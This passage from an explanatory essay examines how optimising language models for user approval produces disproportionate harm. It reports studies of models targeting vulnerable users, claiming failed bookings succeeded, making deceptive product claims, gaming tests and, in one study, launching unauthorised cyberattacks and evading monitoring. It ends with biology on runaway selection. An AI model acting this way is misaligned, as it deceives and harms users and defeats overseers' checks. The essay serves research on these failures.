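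An unwanted goodbye is a trivial harm compared with a lie, but this case is useful because the same live test measured both the gain and the harm. With the aggressive version, hearts rose by 28% and goodbyes by 289%. On the bell-curve scale used earlier to compare El and Zou's results, hearts rose by 0.07 standard deviations and goodbyes by 0.54, so different base rates don't fully explain the asymmetry in the percentages.

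The extra goodbyes can't have produced much of the gain, though. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive a heart. Even if the word caused the whole difference, 2,080 extra goodbyes would account for only about two of the 28 hearts the aggressive version gained. Most of the rest probably came from its more cheerful tone, which was the most visible change. Meta could presumably remove the needless farewells and lose very little of the gain.

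The fall in helpfulness may be harder to avoid. Han and colleagues say some trade-off is unavoidable when a fixed amount of training has to serve several goals. Safety scores also fell in both versions, partly because people rarely give hearts to refusals, even appropriate ones. These scores came from reward models, and the researchers did not publish how often real users received unsafe replies.

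### When a few users receive most of the harm

All three versions of Meta's chatbot used the same reward for everyone, but a model can learn to treat users differently. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed this with simulated users. The researchers started with a small Llama model that had already had safety training. In each round, simulated users talked with the model and gave positive or negative feedback, and the researchers trained it on the conversations with the most positive and most negative feedback.

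In one set of conversations, users told a chatbot acting as a therapist that they were tempted by drugs, violence or theft. Some were what the researchers call gameable, meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The others gave better feedback for responsible advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

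The model could target gameable users because it saw a short description of each user. In the main experiment, these descriptions suggested that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the therapist. The model still targeted these users when the researchers replaced this clue with other differences between the groups, so it didn't need an explicit label for vulnerability.

A short calculation shows how average approval can hide this sort of harm. The numbers are invented, apart from the 2%.

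| | Gameable users (2%) | Other users (98%) | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before training | 40% | 70% | 69.4% |
| Approval after training | 90% | 70% | 70.4% |
| Harmful replies before training | 1% | 1% | 1.0% |
| Harmful replies after training | 80% | 1% | 2.6% |

A company looking at the last column would see approval rise by one point, with no group of users less satisfied. If it checked 100 random conversations, it would expect to find two or three harmful ones, up from one before training. But four out of five replies to the most vulnerable users would be harmful.

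Approval rises by 1.4% in relative terms, while harm rises by 158%. On the bell-curve scale, harm moves about 13 times as far as approval. Under the joint bell curve used earlier to analyse El and Zou's results, harm couldn't move further than the reward, but that calculation assumed that harm and reward were related in the same way across the whole population. That assumption fails when a small group has very different preferences.

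The model targets gameable users because giving harmful replies to everybody would lower average approval. Suppose, with the same numbers, that harmful replies would reduce the other users' approval from 70% to 40%. Giving them to everybody would add one point to average approval from the gameable users and subtract 29 from the rest, so the model has to distinguish between the two groups for harmful replies to raise the average. A harmful reply gains 50 points with a gameable user and loses 30 with anyone else, so it raises expected approval whenever the model's estimated probability that the user is gameable is above 37.5%. Better personalisation can therefore make a harmful strategy raise approval when it would otherwise lower it.

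Standard tests did not detect the problem. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety data during training did little to prevent the harm, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data.

Williams and colleagues also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in one task it produced a subtler problem. The chatbot was supposed to book travel with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. Without the filter, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Filtering stopped the lying, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for instance by mentioning the weather at their destination.

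All the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward harmful replies. The experiment therefore shows what training could do if such users exist, but not how common they are.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated system to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the lead authors worked. It found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations, for example because Claude confirmed a persecution delusion. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily.

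These risks were concentrated largely where the work of Williams and colleagues suggests they would be. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. The risk was also higher when users were in distress or strongly attached to the chatbot.

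In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trained a model on these ratings could therefore reinforce the behaviour, even though hardly anyone encountered its severe form. Sharma and colleagues didn't train a model to test this. Users also chose whether to rate, and those in long, emotional conversations may rate generously whatever the chatbot says.

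After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI's safety team estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries translate as 560,000 people. This estimate doesn't measure the harm caused by the April update, because OpenAI gave no comparable figure from before the update and some of these people would have had symptoms without ever using a chatbot.

### Pleasing answers about disappointing products

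Concentration can't explain every large rise in harm. In *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), training an assistant for user satisfaction made it deceptive in most of the situations where the truth was inconvenient. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech made without regard for whether it is true.

The assistant helped people choose between three products in a simulated shop. It could see some or all of the products' features, while the shopper could see only their prices. For each of 1,200 scenarios, the researchers took the cheapest product and changed what the assistant knew about the feature the shopper wanted. In one version the product had the feature, in another it didn't, and in the third the record didn't include this information. A separate language model then judged what the assistant had claimed.

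They tested two small Llama models from one of their earlier projects, before and after reinforcement learning for immediate user satisfaction. The figures below show how often Llama-3-8b told the shopper that the product had the feature.

| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The record didn't say | 20.9% | 84.5% |
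| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The last two rows show deceptive claims, which rose by 64 and 56 percentage points. Their base rates were high enough that the percentages don't depend on a handful of flagged texts. If the three situations were equally common, a "yes" from the assistant would have matched a confirmed feature 73% of the time before training and 39% after, hardly better than the 33% expected by chance.

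Satisfaction also rose a great deal. After training, more than 80% of responses received the top rating, which Liang and colleagues describe as a 48% increase. They don't say whether they mean percentage points, which would put the starting share at around 32%, or a relative rise, which would put it at around 54%. On the bell-curve scale, satisfaction rose by about 1.3 or 0.7 standard deviations, while the two kinds of deceptive claim rose by 1.8 and 1.7. Under either reading, deception rose more than satisfaction, and this also holds in percentage points and in relative terms. The comparison is approximate because the satisfaction ratings came from the original shopping scenarios and the deception rates from the altered ones.

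The assistant had not simply become confused about the products. The researchers asked it multiple-choice questions about the features and compared the probabilities it gave with the claims it made to shoppers. They summarise the result in a Bullshit Index:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

The index is 0 when claims perfectly follow beliefs or consistently contradict them, as a systematic liar's would, and 1 when claims and beliefs are unrelated. Training raised the index by 0.285. The assistant's beliefs stayed fairly accurate but had much less influence on what it told people.

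This fits the explanation that a model fabricates when it runs out of true things to say, as the courtroom prosecutor did. When the cheapest product had the feature, the assistant could please the shopper honestly. Otherwise, it had to disappoint or mislead them, and its reward depended on how satisfied they were while they couldn't check its answer.

The researchers designed the test to create that conflict, so it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary shopping assistant would lie. In less specialised tests, covering 2,400 scenarios and 100 kinds of AI assistant, training increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and misleading half-truths by roughly 8 to 10%, compared with 27 to 58% in the shop.

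Human raters also disagreed about what counted as bullshit. Their agreement on the four categories was between 0.03 and 0.18, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The automated judge matched the majority of raters 70 to 90% of the time, but a majority is a weak standard when raters disagree this much. This is less of a problem for the figures on deceptive claims, because there the researchers knew what the record contained and the judge only had to decide whether the assistant had said yes.

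Liang and colleagues estimated how much worse people's purchases turned out when a response contained each of these categories. Half-truths, such as praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its risks, did nearly twice as much damage after training as before. Empty rhetoric did no measurable damage before or after. A harm rate that counted both equally would obscure the more serious change.

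### How much people want flattery

How much a company would lose by removing sycophancy depends partly on how much its users like it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) provides the most direct evidence. It found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when the users described manipulating or deceiving someone. It also reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot.

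Participants rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. The flattery also made them less inclined to act for other people's benefit. Being told they were right seems to have caused the model's added appeal as well as the harm, so removing that validation would presumably remove both.

The public response to HH suggests the opposite. The people in OpenAI's A/B test liked it, but many users complained as soon as OpenAI released it to everyone. People may like flattery in a single reply but find it irritating after seeing a lot of it, or after comparing notes and learning that the chatbot flatters everyone. However, the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, and the majority may have been happy with it.

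Demand for the older, warmer model also seems to have come from a small group of users. Fortune (2026) reports that only 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, were still using GPT-4o every day when OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in February 2026. Some of them were deeply attached to it and felt that the newer model lacked its understanding. A company could lose these users with little effect on its total user numbers, but they may include some of the people the old model harmed most.

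Researchers can also count harmless behaviour as harmful. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a difficult message or tell them what to do may want to hand over the decision, and Sharma and colleagues accept that the higher ratings could reflect a lasting human desire to defer. Encouragement can also be useful, and telling a nervous person that their plan is sensible is sycophantic only if the plan is not sensible.

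In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) argues that AI companies are repeating social media's mistakes by training for narrow measures such as approval and engagement. The comparison is fair for the incentives, but Facebook's experience with the angry reaction may be too hopeful a guide to chatbots, which can't simply show people a different post.

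Several of these researchers suggest replacing quick reactions with measures of longer-term satisfaction. Han and colleagues propose training on trust or on whether users come back. Neither measure would necessarily help, because people came back to HH more often and participants in the flattery experiments trusted the sycophantic model more. If shoppers gave their ratings after opening the box, a high rating would be much harder to win with a false promise.

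## Reward hacking as optimisation pressure rises

Meta's test of heart reactions suggests that harm depends partly on how hard a company trains for approval. Tripling the weight that Han and colleagues gave to hearts almost tripled the gain in hearts but quadrupled the loss in helpfulness. Most of the increase in needless goodbyes, however, came at the lower weight. Two weights are too few to draw a curve, but researchers at OpenAI had already measured much longer curves in 2022 by using a model in place of people.

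### A large model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how the true quality of answers changes as optimisation pushes a predicted score higher. Paying people to judge every stage would have cost too much, so they used the scores of a reward model with six billion parameters as the measure of true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on about 90,000 of this "gold" model's comparisons between pairs of answers. These smaller models served as proxies. The researchers then optimised a language model's answers for a proxy's score and recorded how the gold score changed.

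The researchers optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning, unlike best-of-n sampling, changes the model itself.

To measure how far either method had moved the answers from their starting point, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence:

KL = average of log(p(y) / p₀(y))

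Here y is an answer produced after optimisation, and p₀(y) and p(y) are its probabilities before and after optimisation. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.19 nats for two answers and 5.9 for a thousand.

The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes to a model, doubling the change quadruples the KL divergence but doubles d. In the reinforcement learning runs, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d is also a rough measure of the length of training.

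Two simple formulas fitted the rise in gold score, R:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the true score kept rising for longer. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

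### Where the true score peaks

The true score peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n sampling, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and its height is β times that value of d.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 in best-of-n sampling, and the proxy score rises by one point for each unit of d. The true score then peaks at d = 2. The constants are invented, but Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores rose roughly in a straight line.

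| Distance d | Approximate number of answers | Rise in proxy score | Rise in true score | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 25 | 1.50 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 24 million | 4.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 |

The shortfall is βd², so it starts tiny and grows with the square of the distance. Early optimisation therefore raises the true score a lot and adds little to the shortfall. The first half unit of distance raises the true score by 0.44, while the half unit just before the peak raises it by only 0.06 and adds 0.44 to the shortfall.

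As optimisation approaches the peak, the ratio of extra loss to extra benefit grows without limit. At d = 1, half of a small further rise in the proxy score is real benefit, so the loss equals the benefit. At d = 1.9, only a twentieth is real, so the loss is 19 times the benefit. The ratio also grows without limit for any other harm that is still rising at the peak, even slowly, because the extra benefit falls to zero. A comparison of two late versions of a model could therefore show an alarming ratio even if neither the harm nor the benefit had changed much. In this example, the total loss from the start of optimisation to the peak is only as large as the total true gain.

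The true gain falls more slowly after its peak with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n sampling. At twice the peak distance, best-of-n sampling has lost all of its true gain, while reinforcement learning has lost 39%, whatever the values of α and β. Reinforcement learning also needs a much larger KL divergence to get the same improvement, so a divergence that is dangerous with one method may be harmless with the other.

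In Gao and colleagues' runs, the usual KL penalty made the model stop earlier on the same curve but did not improve its true score at a given KL distance. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Why more optimisation makes answers worse

Even a proxy that is right on average overstates the quality of the answers it scores highest. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus random noise, and the true score and the noise have equal variance. When an answer's proxy score is far above average, on average only half of that lead comes from a higher true score, and the rest is noise. But this kind of noise can't explain why the true score would peak and then fall as the proxy score rises, since half of every further gain would still be real.

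The true score falls only if the proxy ranks unusual answers wrongly. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns to score longer answers higher because they won in its training data. This works for ordinary lengths, but optimisation eventually produces answers so long that the extra length makes them worse.

One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy picked "A sponge" from ten answers and a tornado from 100. It scored the tornado at 0.90 and the sponge at 0.23, while the gold model scored them at −0.34 and 0.48. The proxy picked a pothole from 30,000 answers, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge. The smooth curves are averages over many questions, and the gold model's own scores for riddles are questionable.

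### Mispredicting an audience and misleading it

In this experiment, the gold model stands in for the audience. If it had given a false claim a high score, the claim would have counted as an improvement. The curves therefore show how optimisation exploits a poor prediction of what the audience wants. They leave out the audience's own mistakes, an omission that Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work.

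Meta's failed chatbot version, whose replies the reward model overrated, fits the curves well. El and Zou's result differs because their simulated audience both supplied the training signal and judged the gain. Their excess win rate therefore corresponds to the proxy column in the table, which keeps rising whatever happens to the true score. Only their survey of human shoppers used an independent audience, and the trained models were still ahead in that survey.

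El and Zou's models also probably had not moved far enough to reach a peak. Choosing the better of two drafts moves the output by at most 0.19 nats, or a d of 0.44. In the example above, the true score is only 11% below the proxy at that distance. Text feedback may have moved the models further, but they trained for only one pass through the data.

Over-optimisation therefore probably doesn't explain disinformation that appeared so early. The covariance rule is a simpler explanation, because under it a harm that readers mildly prefer starts to rise with the first step of training. A company can't assume it is safe just because it stops training well before the peak.

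KL divergence is also a poor way to detect rare harms. The whole rise in Qwen's invented figures can require a KL divergence of as little as 0.02 nats, because about 97% of posts need not change in this respect. That is roughly a tenth of the KL divergence from choosing between two drafts. Gao and colleagues likewise warn that a well-targeted change can substantially alter a model's behaviour with little KL divergence.

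Wei and colleagues' prosecutors were nearer to the late part of a curve, but their persuasion gain levelled off because the juror's belief had reached the end of the scale, not because the juror had begun to see through the arguments.

Developers can reduce over-optimisation by collecting fresh judgements as the model changes. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the true score. They expect this to hold only up to some number of rounds. Fresh judgements correct a reward model that wrongly predicts what the audience prefers, but if the audience can't recognise a false claim, new votes would reward the same falsehoods.

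### Newer models and training methods

The reinforcement learning formula also fits results from methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4's preferences as the true score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

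Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the original experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, M, from 600 to 300,000. They also proved a limit on the true gain in a simplified model where the quality of answers follows a bell curve:

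true gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the permitted KL divergence, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given question. When K is smaller than the logarithm, the limit rises in proportion to d, which explains the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves. Once K exceeds the logarithm, only more data, not more optimisation, can raise the limit.

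More data helps only a little. With p set to 1 for simplicity, increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 would raise the data limit by only about a quarter. In the experiment, the best true score at each M did rise roughly with the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact shape. A company that trains harder every year on slightly more feedback should therefore expect to reach the peak eventually.

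Evidence on the effect of language model size is mixed. Gao and colleagues compared models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The larger model started with better answers and gained less, but over-optimised to the same degree.

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that larger models hacked less. They trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones, using a crude reward that favoured refusal. A much larger model then classed 42.6% of the 2-billion-parameter model's outputs as reward hacking, compared with 18.3% of the 32-billion-parameter model's. Even so, 54.9% of the largest model's outputs were worse than before reinforcement learning. The largest model's hacking rate was lower, at 11.9%, when the reward also compared the output with a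 reference answer.

The training algorithm also affects how often models hack the reward. Yao and colleagues tested three current algorithms with a reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and deducted a point for anything else. With RLOO, the hacking rate was 67 to 68% at every model size tested. With GRPO, which scales rewards within each group of outputs and so dampens extreme ones, it was 48 to 53%. With DAPO, it fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 45.5% at 8 billion. These differences are large enough that a harm rate measured with one algorithm is a poor guide to the rate with another.

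Many developers now also use generative reward models, which are language models that assess an answer in words instead of only scoring it. Yao and colleagues found that rewarding visual evidence raised hacking when a program searched for keywords but lowered it when a model with vision judged the answer. But the same model judged answers in both training and the final evaluation, so the trained models may partly have learned to produce what that model rates highly.

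Generative judges have weaknesses of their own. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) asked a model to link two words through a chain of common phrases and then list every possible flaw in its answer. GPT-5-mini determined the reward by checking whether the links were valid. Because the judge also read the list of flaws, an honest list made it more likely to reject a link. Optimisation therefore favoured responses that omitted the criticism or immediately retracted it, which a keyword search would not have rewarded.

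### Exploits that appear suddenly

Smooth curves can be falsely reassuring, because a model may behave well until it finds an exploit. Gao and colleagues note that Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found abrupt changes in behaviour, which the paper calls phase transitions, in some of the environments tested.

A steady process can also produce a change that looks abrupt. Suppose a model uses an exploit in one output out of 10,000, and each training step doubles the odds of using it.

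| Training step | Outputs that use the exploit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 7 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 9.3% |
| 13 | 45% |
| 16 | 87% |

Someone who checked 100 outputs at step 7 would expect to find one exploit and might dismiss it as chance. Six steps later, nearly half the outputs would contain it. If the exploit greatly increases reward, the gain would rise just as suddenly, so a threshold alone does not make harm grow faster than the gain.

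A model has to produce an exploit at least once before training can reinforce it. This may be why EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports so little hacking. The researchers scored a model's code with a secure checker and with one the model could fool, and measured hacking by the gap between the two scores. The gap grew a fifth as fast as the reward, and part of it came from honest mistakes that weak tests missed. No training run within their budget produced a high rate of hacking.

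More capable models may find exploits that weaker ones miss. Wang and colleagues expect cheating to escalate as capability and optimisation pressure rise. Models would first exaggerate features that judges reward, such as length and flattery, then manipulate the judge, and finally tamper with the tests. If they are right, a curve measured on a small model may leave out the worst behaviour of a large one. Gao and colleagues give this caveat about their curves, since their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately.

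### Rare outputs with enormous scores

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study proxies that occasionally give an output far too high a score. They model the proxy reward as the true value plus an error, and call the error heavy-tailed if the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t². An error above 1,000 then occurs in one output in a million. If training makes such outputs 1% of the total, the average reward rises by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats. Errors above a million are far rarer, but they have to occur in only one output in 100,000 to add the same 10 points, and the KL divergence is then only 0.00015 nats. In theory, a model that exploits ever rarer errors can reach any average reward with almost no KL divergence and no improvement in true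 value.

With an exponential tail, where the chance of an error above t is e^(−t), gaining the same 10 points takes about 10 nats of KL divergence, however rare the error. A KL deduction can then limit reward hacking. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the deduction lets the true value rise indefinitely. Independence is a strong assumption, and they doubt that it holds in practice.

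Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that their rewards were mostly light-tailed. They searched for text that one of the models would overrate and found a high-scoring sequence, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have required 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The danger for these models was therefore theoretical, although Kwa and colleagues note that heavy tails are common in the real world and that future rewards may have them.

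Heavy tails can't explain El and Zou's results, since a vote counts the same however much a reader loves a post. They could matter for a company that trains on shares or revenue, where one viral post may outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. Kwa and colleagues suggest that in that case, with the KL divergence held fixed, training would tend to make each hack more extreme instead of more frequent. The harm rate would then be misleading, because it would change little while the worst outputs became much worse.

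### When cheating spreads

Training a model to do better on one task can also make it behave harmfully on others. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues fine-tuned models on synthetic documents, then trained them in coding environments that Anthropic uses for its real products. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes the resulting misalignment as strong and consistent. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), Beigi, Jin and colleagues cite the 2025 study as evidence that a model that has learned to cheat may behave well only while someone is watching.

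*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, a later Anthropic study, describes a large model trained on 80 production environments that the researchers knew to be hackable. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the task at hand. Its harmful actions served the goal that training had rewarded but went far beyond the cheating it had practised.

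Reward hacking can also spread to other behaviour on a smaller scale. Beigi and colleagues trained a model to exploit a reward in programming tasks and found 22.5% more sycophancy, although the training had not rewarded flattery. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that fine-tuning on fairly harmless cheating led to worse cheating, and more so in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. All its tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, so the cheating only had to generalise to similar tasks.

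The main counterexample is the study without egregious misalignment. Its model learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone and sometimes found new tricks in unfamiliar environments, but its behaviour hardly changed except when it was pursuing easy reward. The synthetic documents in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment may have contributed to the difference, for instance by teaching the model what sort of system cheats. This is only a guess, because the two studies also differ in other ways.

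When cheating spreads beyond the trained task, comparing gain and harm on that task alone will understate how disproportionate the harm is. A shopping assistant that has learned to mislead customers might also give worse medical advice, which wins it no sales. None of the experiments on simulated customers, voters or readers tested for such spread.

### Removing the cheating and keeping the gain

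Beigi and colleagues report one of the clearest cases of a small gain accompanied by a large harm. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on programming tasks in which it could either solve the problem or game the tests, for example by writing the expected outputs into its code. They measured the real gain on tests the model had not seen.

| Version of the model | Solutions that gamed the tests | Unseen tests passed |
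|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| With a KL deduction | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| With an auditor | 18.4% | 38.4% |

On the bell-curve scale, ordinary reinforcement learning shifted gaming by about 1.9 standard deviations and the pass rate by only 0.15. The low base rate therefore explains very little of this difference.

The auditor is a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal activity. Beigi and colleagues first trained it against a second language model, whose task was to earn high rewards by cheating undetected. During the main training, the auditor cut the reward for any answer it classified as exploitative. This removed nearly three-quarters of the rise in gaming and left the pass rate slightly higher than before. The KL deduction removed only a quarter of the rise and about two-fifths of the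 gain, presumably because it held back useful changes along with harmful ones.

Most of the cheating was therefore unnecessary for the improvement users would have cared about, a higher pass rate on unseen tests. But the model was trained on a proxy for that pass rate, and a company may compete on the proxy itself. Biddulph and Carroll measured both the proxy and the pass rate on unseen tests.

One language model repeatedly rewrote the instructions for another, which was itself left unchanged, and kept the versions that earned more reward. The optimised instructions usually described the cheating in plain English. In the word-chain task, for example, some told the model not to include criticism. A further model then deleted only the parts that encouraged the cheating. The table gives the word-chain results, with rewards on a scale from 0 to 1.

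| Instructions | Responses that hid flaws | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 47.0% | 0.392 |
| After removing the described exploit | 24.7% | 0.492 |
| After removing "any" exploit, with no description given | 43.4% | 0.412 |

Biddulph and Carroll conclude that removal improves alignment while preserving legitimate gains. The word-chain figures support this, but the whole increase in true reward came from the return of honest self-criticism, not from better word chains. Half of the true reward is for the chain and half is for the self-criticism, which the cheating responses lacked. When the two halves are separated, the chains have an average score of about 0.25 before the removal and 0.23 after it.

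The proxy reward fell after the removal in all three tasks, so some of the competitive gain had depended on cheating. The same seems true of the prosecutors that Wei and colleagues penalised. Users would be better off with the edited instructions, but a company that edited them would score below a rival that did not.

In the other two tasks, some loss was inevitable. One used multiple-choice questions, and in half of these a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned the reward, so honest answers to those questions scored nothing. The other rewarded agreeing with delusional ideas, but only when the user trusted AI uncritically. The researchers had built the exploits as separate parts of each task, so unsurprisingly they could remove them separately. A sales pitch would be harder to edit if the same sentence were both vivid and slightly false.

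Exploits may also be easier to remove from optimised instructions than from a trained model. In two of the three tasks, no set of instructions matched the reward that reinforcement learning achieved, so the test did not reach the strongest optimisation pressure. Models trained by reinforcement learning also mentioned the exploits less consistently in their written reasoning, so a developer would have less text to delete.

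Finally, someone has to recognise the exploit. In the word-chain task, the editing model helped little unless the researchers told it what to look for, because an instruction to leave out criticism looks innocent to anyone who doesn't know the user asked for criticism. Traces of an exploit can also survive the edit. One set of instructions only told the model to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", and the model responded by supporting users' delusions with pseudoscience.

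## Runaway selection and the long tails of widowbirds

In the reward-hacking experiments, the reward stayed the same while the model learned to exploit it. In animal mate choice, by contrast, the preference for an ornament may grow along with the ornament. Biologists call this runaway selection, and it could explain why harm keeps growing while nobody gains. This explanation applies to AI only if an audience's preferences change in response to what models produce.

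### Cutting and lengthening tails

Male long-tailed widowbirds have black plumage and a tail about half a metre long, while the females are drab. Andersson (1982), in *Female choice selects for extreme tail length in a widowbird*, tested whether the females' choice of mates could explain the long tail. Andersson caught males with breeding territories in the Kenyan highlands, then shortened some of their tails and glued extra length onto others.

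Andersson used two control groups. Birds in one group received only coloured rings. He cut the tails of birds in the other and glued them back at their original length, because he was concerned that the operation itself might affect the results, according to an interview in Sridhar (2017), *Revisiting Andersson 1982*. An assistant held each bird while Andersson glued its tail with fast-setting superglue, so they could release it at once.

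Females nest in tall grass inside a male's territory, so the number of nests indicates how many mates he has attracted. Andersson searched each territory weekly until the breeding season ended, walking in parallel lines about two metres apart. The groups had not differed significantly before the treatment, according to Stanford University's *Sexual Selection*. Afterwards, males with lengthened tails gained the most new nests and males with shortened tails the fewest.

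Males with shortened tails kept their territories as long as the others did, so long tails did not seem to help males compete for land. Andersson had no DNA tests to show who had fathered the young, and the experiment could not show why females liked long tails. But females evidently preferred longer tails than the males naturally had. Something, presumably the burden of carrying such a tail, must have kept longer tails from evolving.

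One breeding season is too short to show whether the females' taste had itself grown as tails lengthened over many generations.

### Fisher's argument

The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher proposed in 1915 that female preference could enlarge a male ornament until it reduced survival. At first, males with a slightly larger ornament also survive slightly better, so females who notice the ornament choose better mates. These females tend to have sons with the ornament and daughters with the preference. Genes for the two therefore come to occur together, so the preference also spreads whenever ornamented males have more offspring. A stronger preference then favours a larger ornament, even after the ornament has begun to reduce survival.

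Mark Kirkpatrick's 1982 model reduces the argument to two genes. One gives males an ornament that lowers their survival, and the other gives females a preference for it. Suppose the ornament kills a fifth of the males that have it, and females with the preference are three times as likely to choose an ornamented male as a plain one. If fewer than 12.5% of females have the preference, the ornament disappears. If more than 30% have it, every male ends up with the ornament, even if most females have no preference.

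Between those limits, each share of choosy females has a share of ornamented males at which the ornament's extra matings exactly offset its extra deaths. These points form a line of equilibria. Beyond the upper limit, the ornament benefits a male only by giving him an advantage over males without it. Once all males have it, none gains an extra mate from it, but it still kills a fifth of them.

Mead and Arnold (2004) point out in *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection* that models with two genes can't produce a runaway. A male in such a model either has the ornament or lacks it, so the ornament can't keep growing.

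### When taste moves faster than the ornament

Russell Lande's 1981 model allows continuous growth, because many genes affect both the ornament and the preference. Uyeda, Arnold and colleagues (2009), in *Drift Promotes Speciation by Sexual Selection*, use a version in which each female has an ideal ornament size. Let z be the average ornament and y the average ideal, both measured from the size that is best for survival. The force of selection on the ornament is then

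β = (y − z)/ν² − z/ω²

The first term is the pull towards what females like, and the second is the pull back towards the best size for survival. A large ν² means that females are tolerant of males who miss their ideal, and a large ω² means that survival depends little on ornament size. In each generation, the averages change by

change in z = ½Gβ

change in y = ½Bβ

G is the inherited variation in the ornament. B is the inherited covariance between ornament and preference, which exists because choosy females mate with ornamented males. The ½ appears because selection acts only on males. Selection does not act on the preference directly, so the preference changes only through its link with the ornament, which biologists call a correlated response.

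The two pulls balance when β = 0, which gives the line of equilibria:

y = (1 + α)z, where α = ν²/ω²

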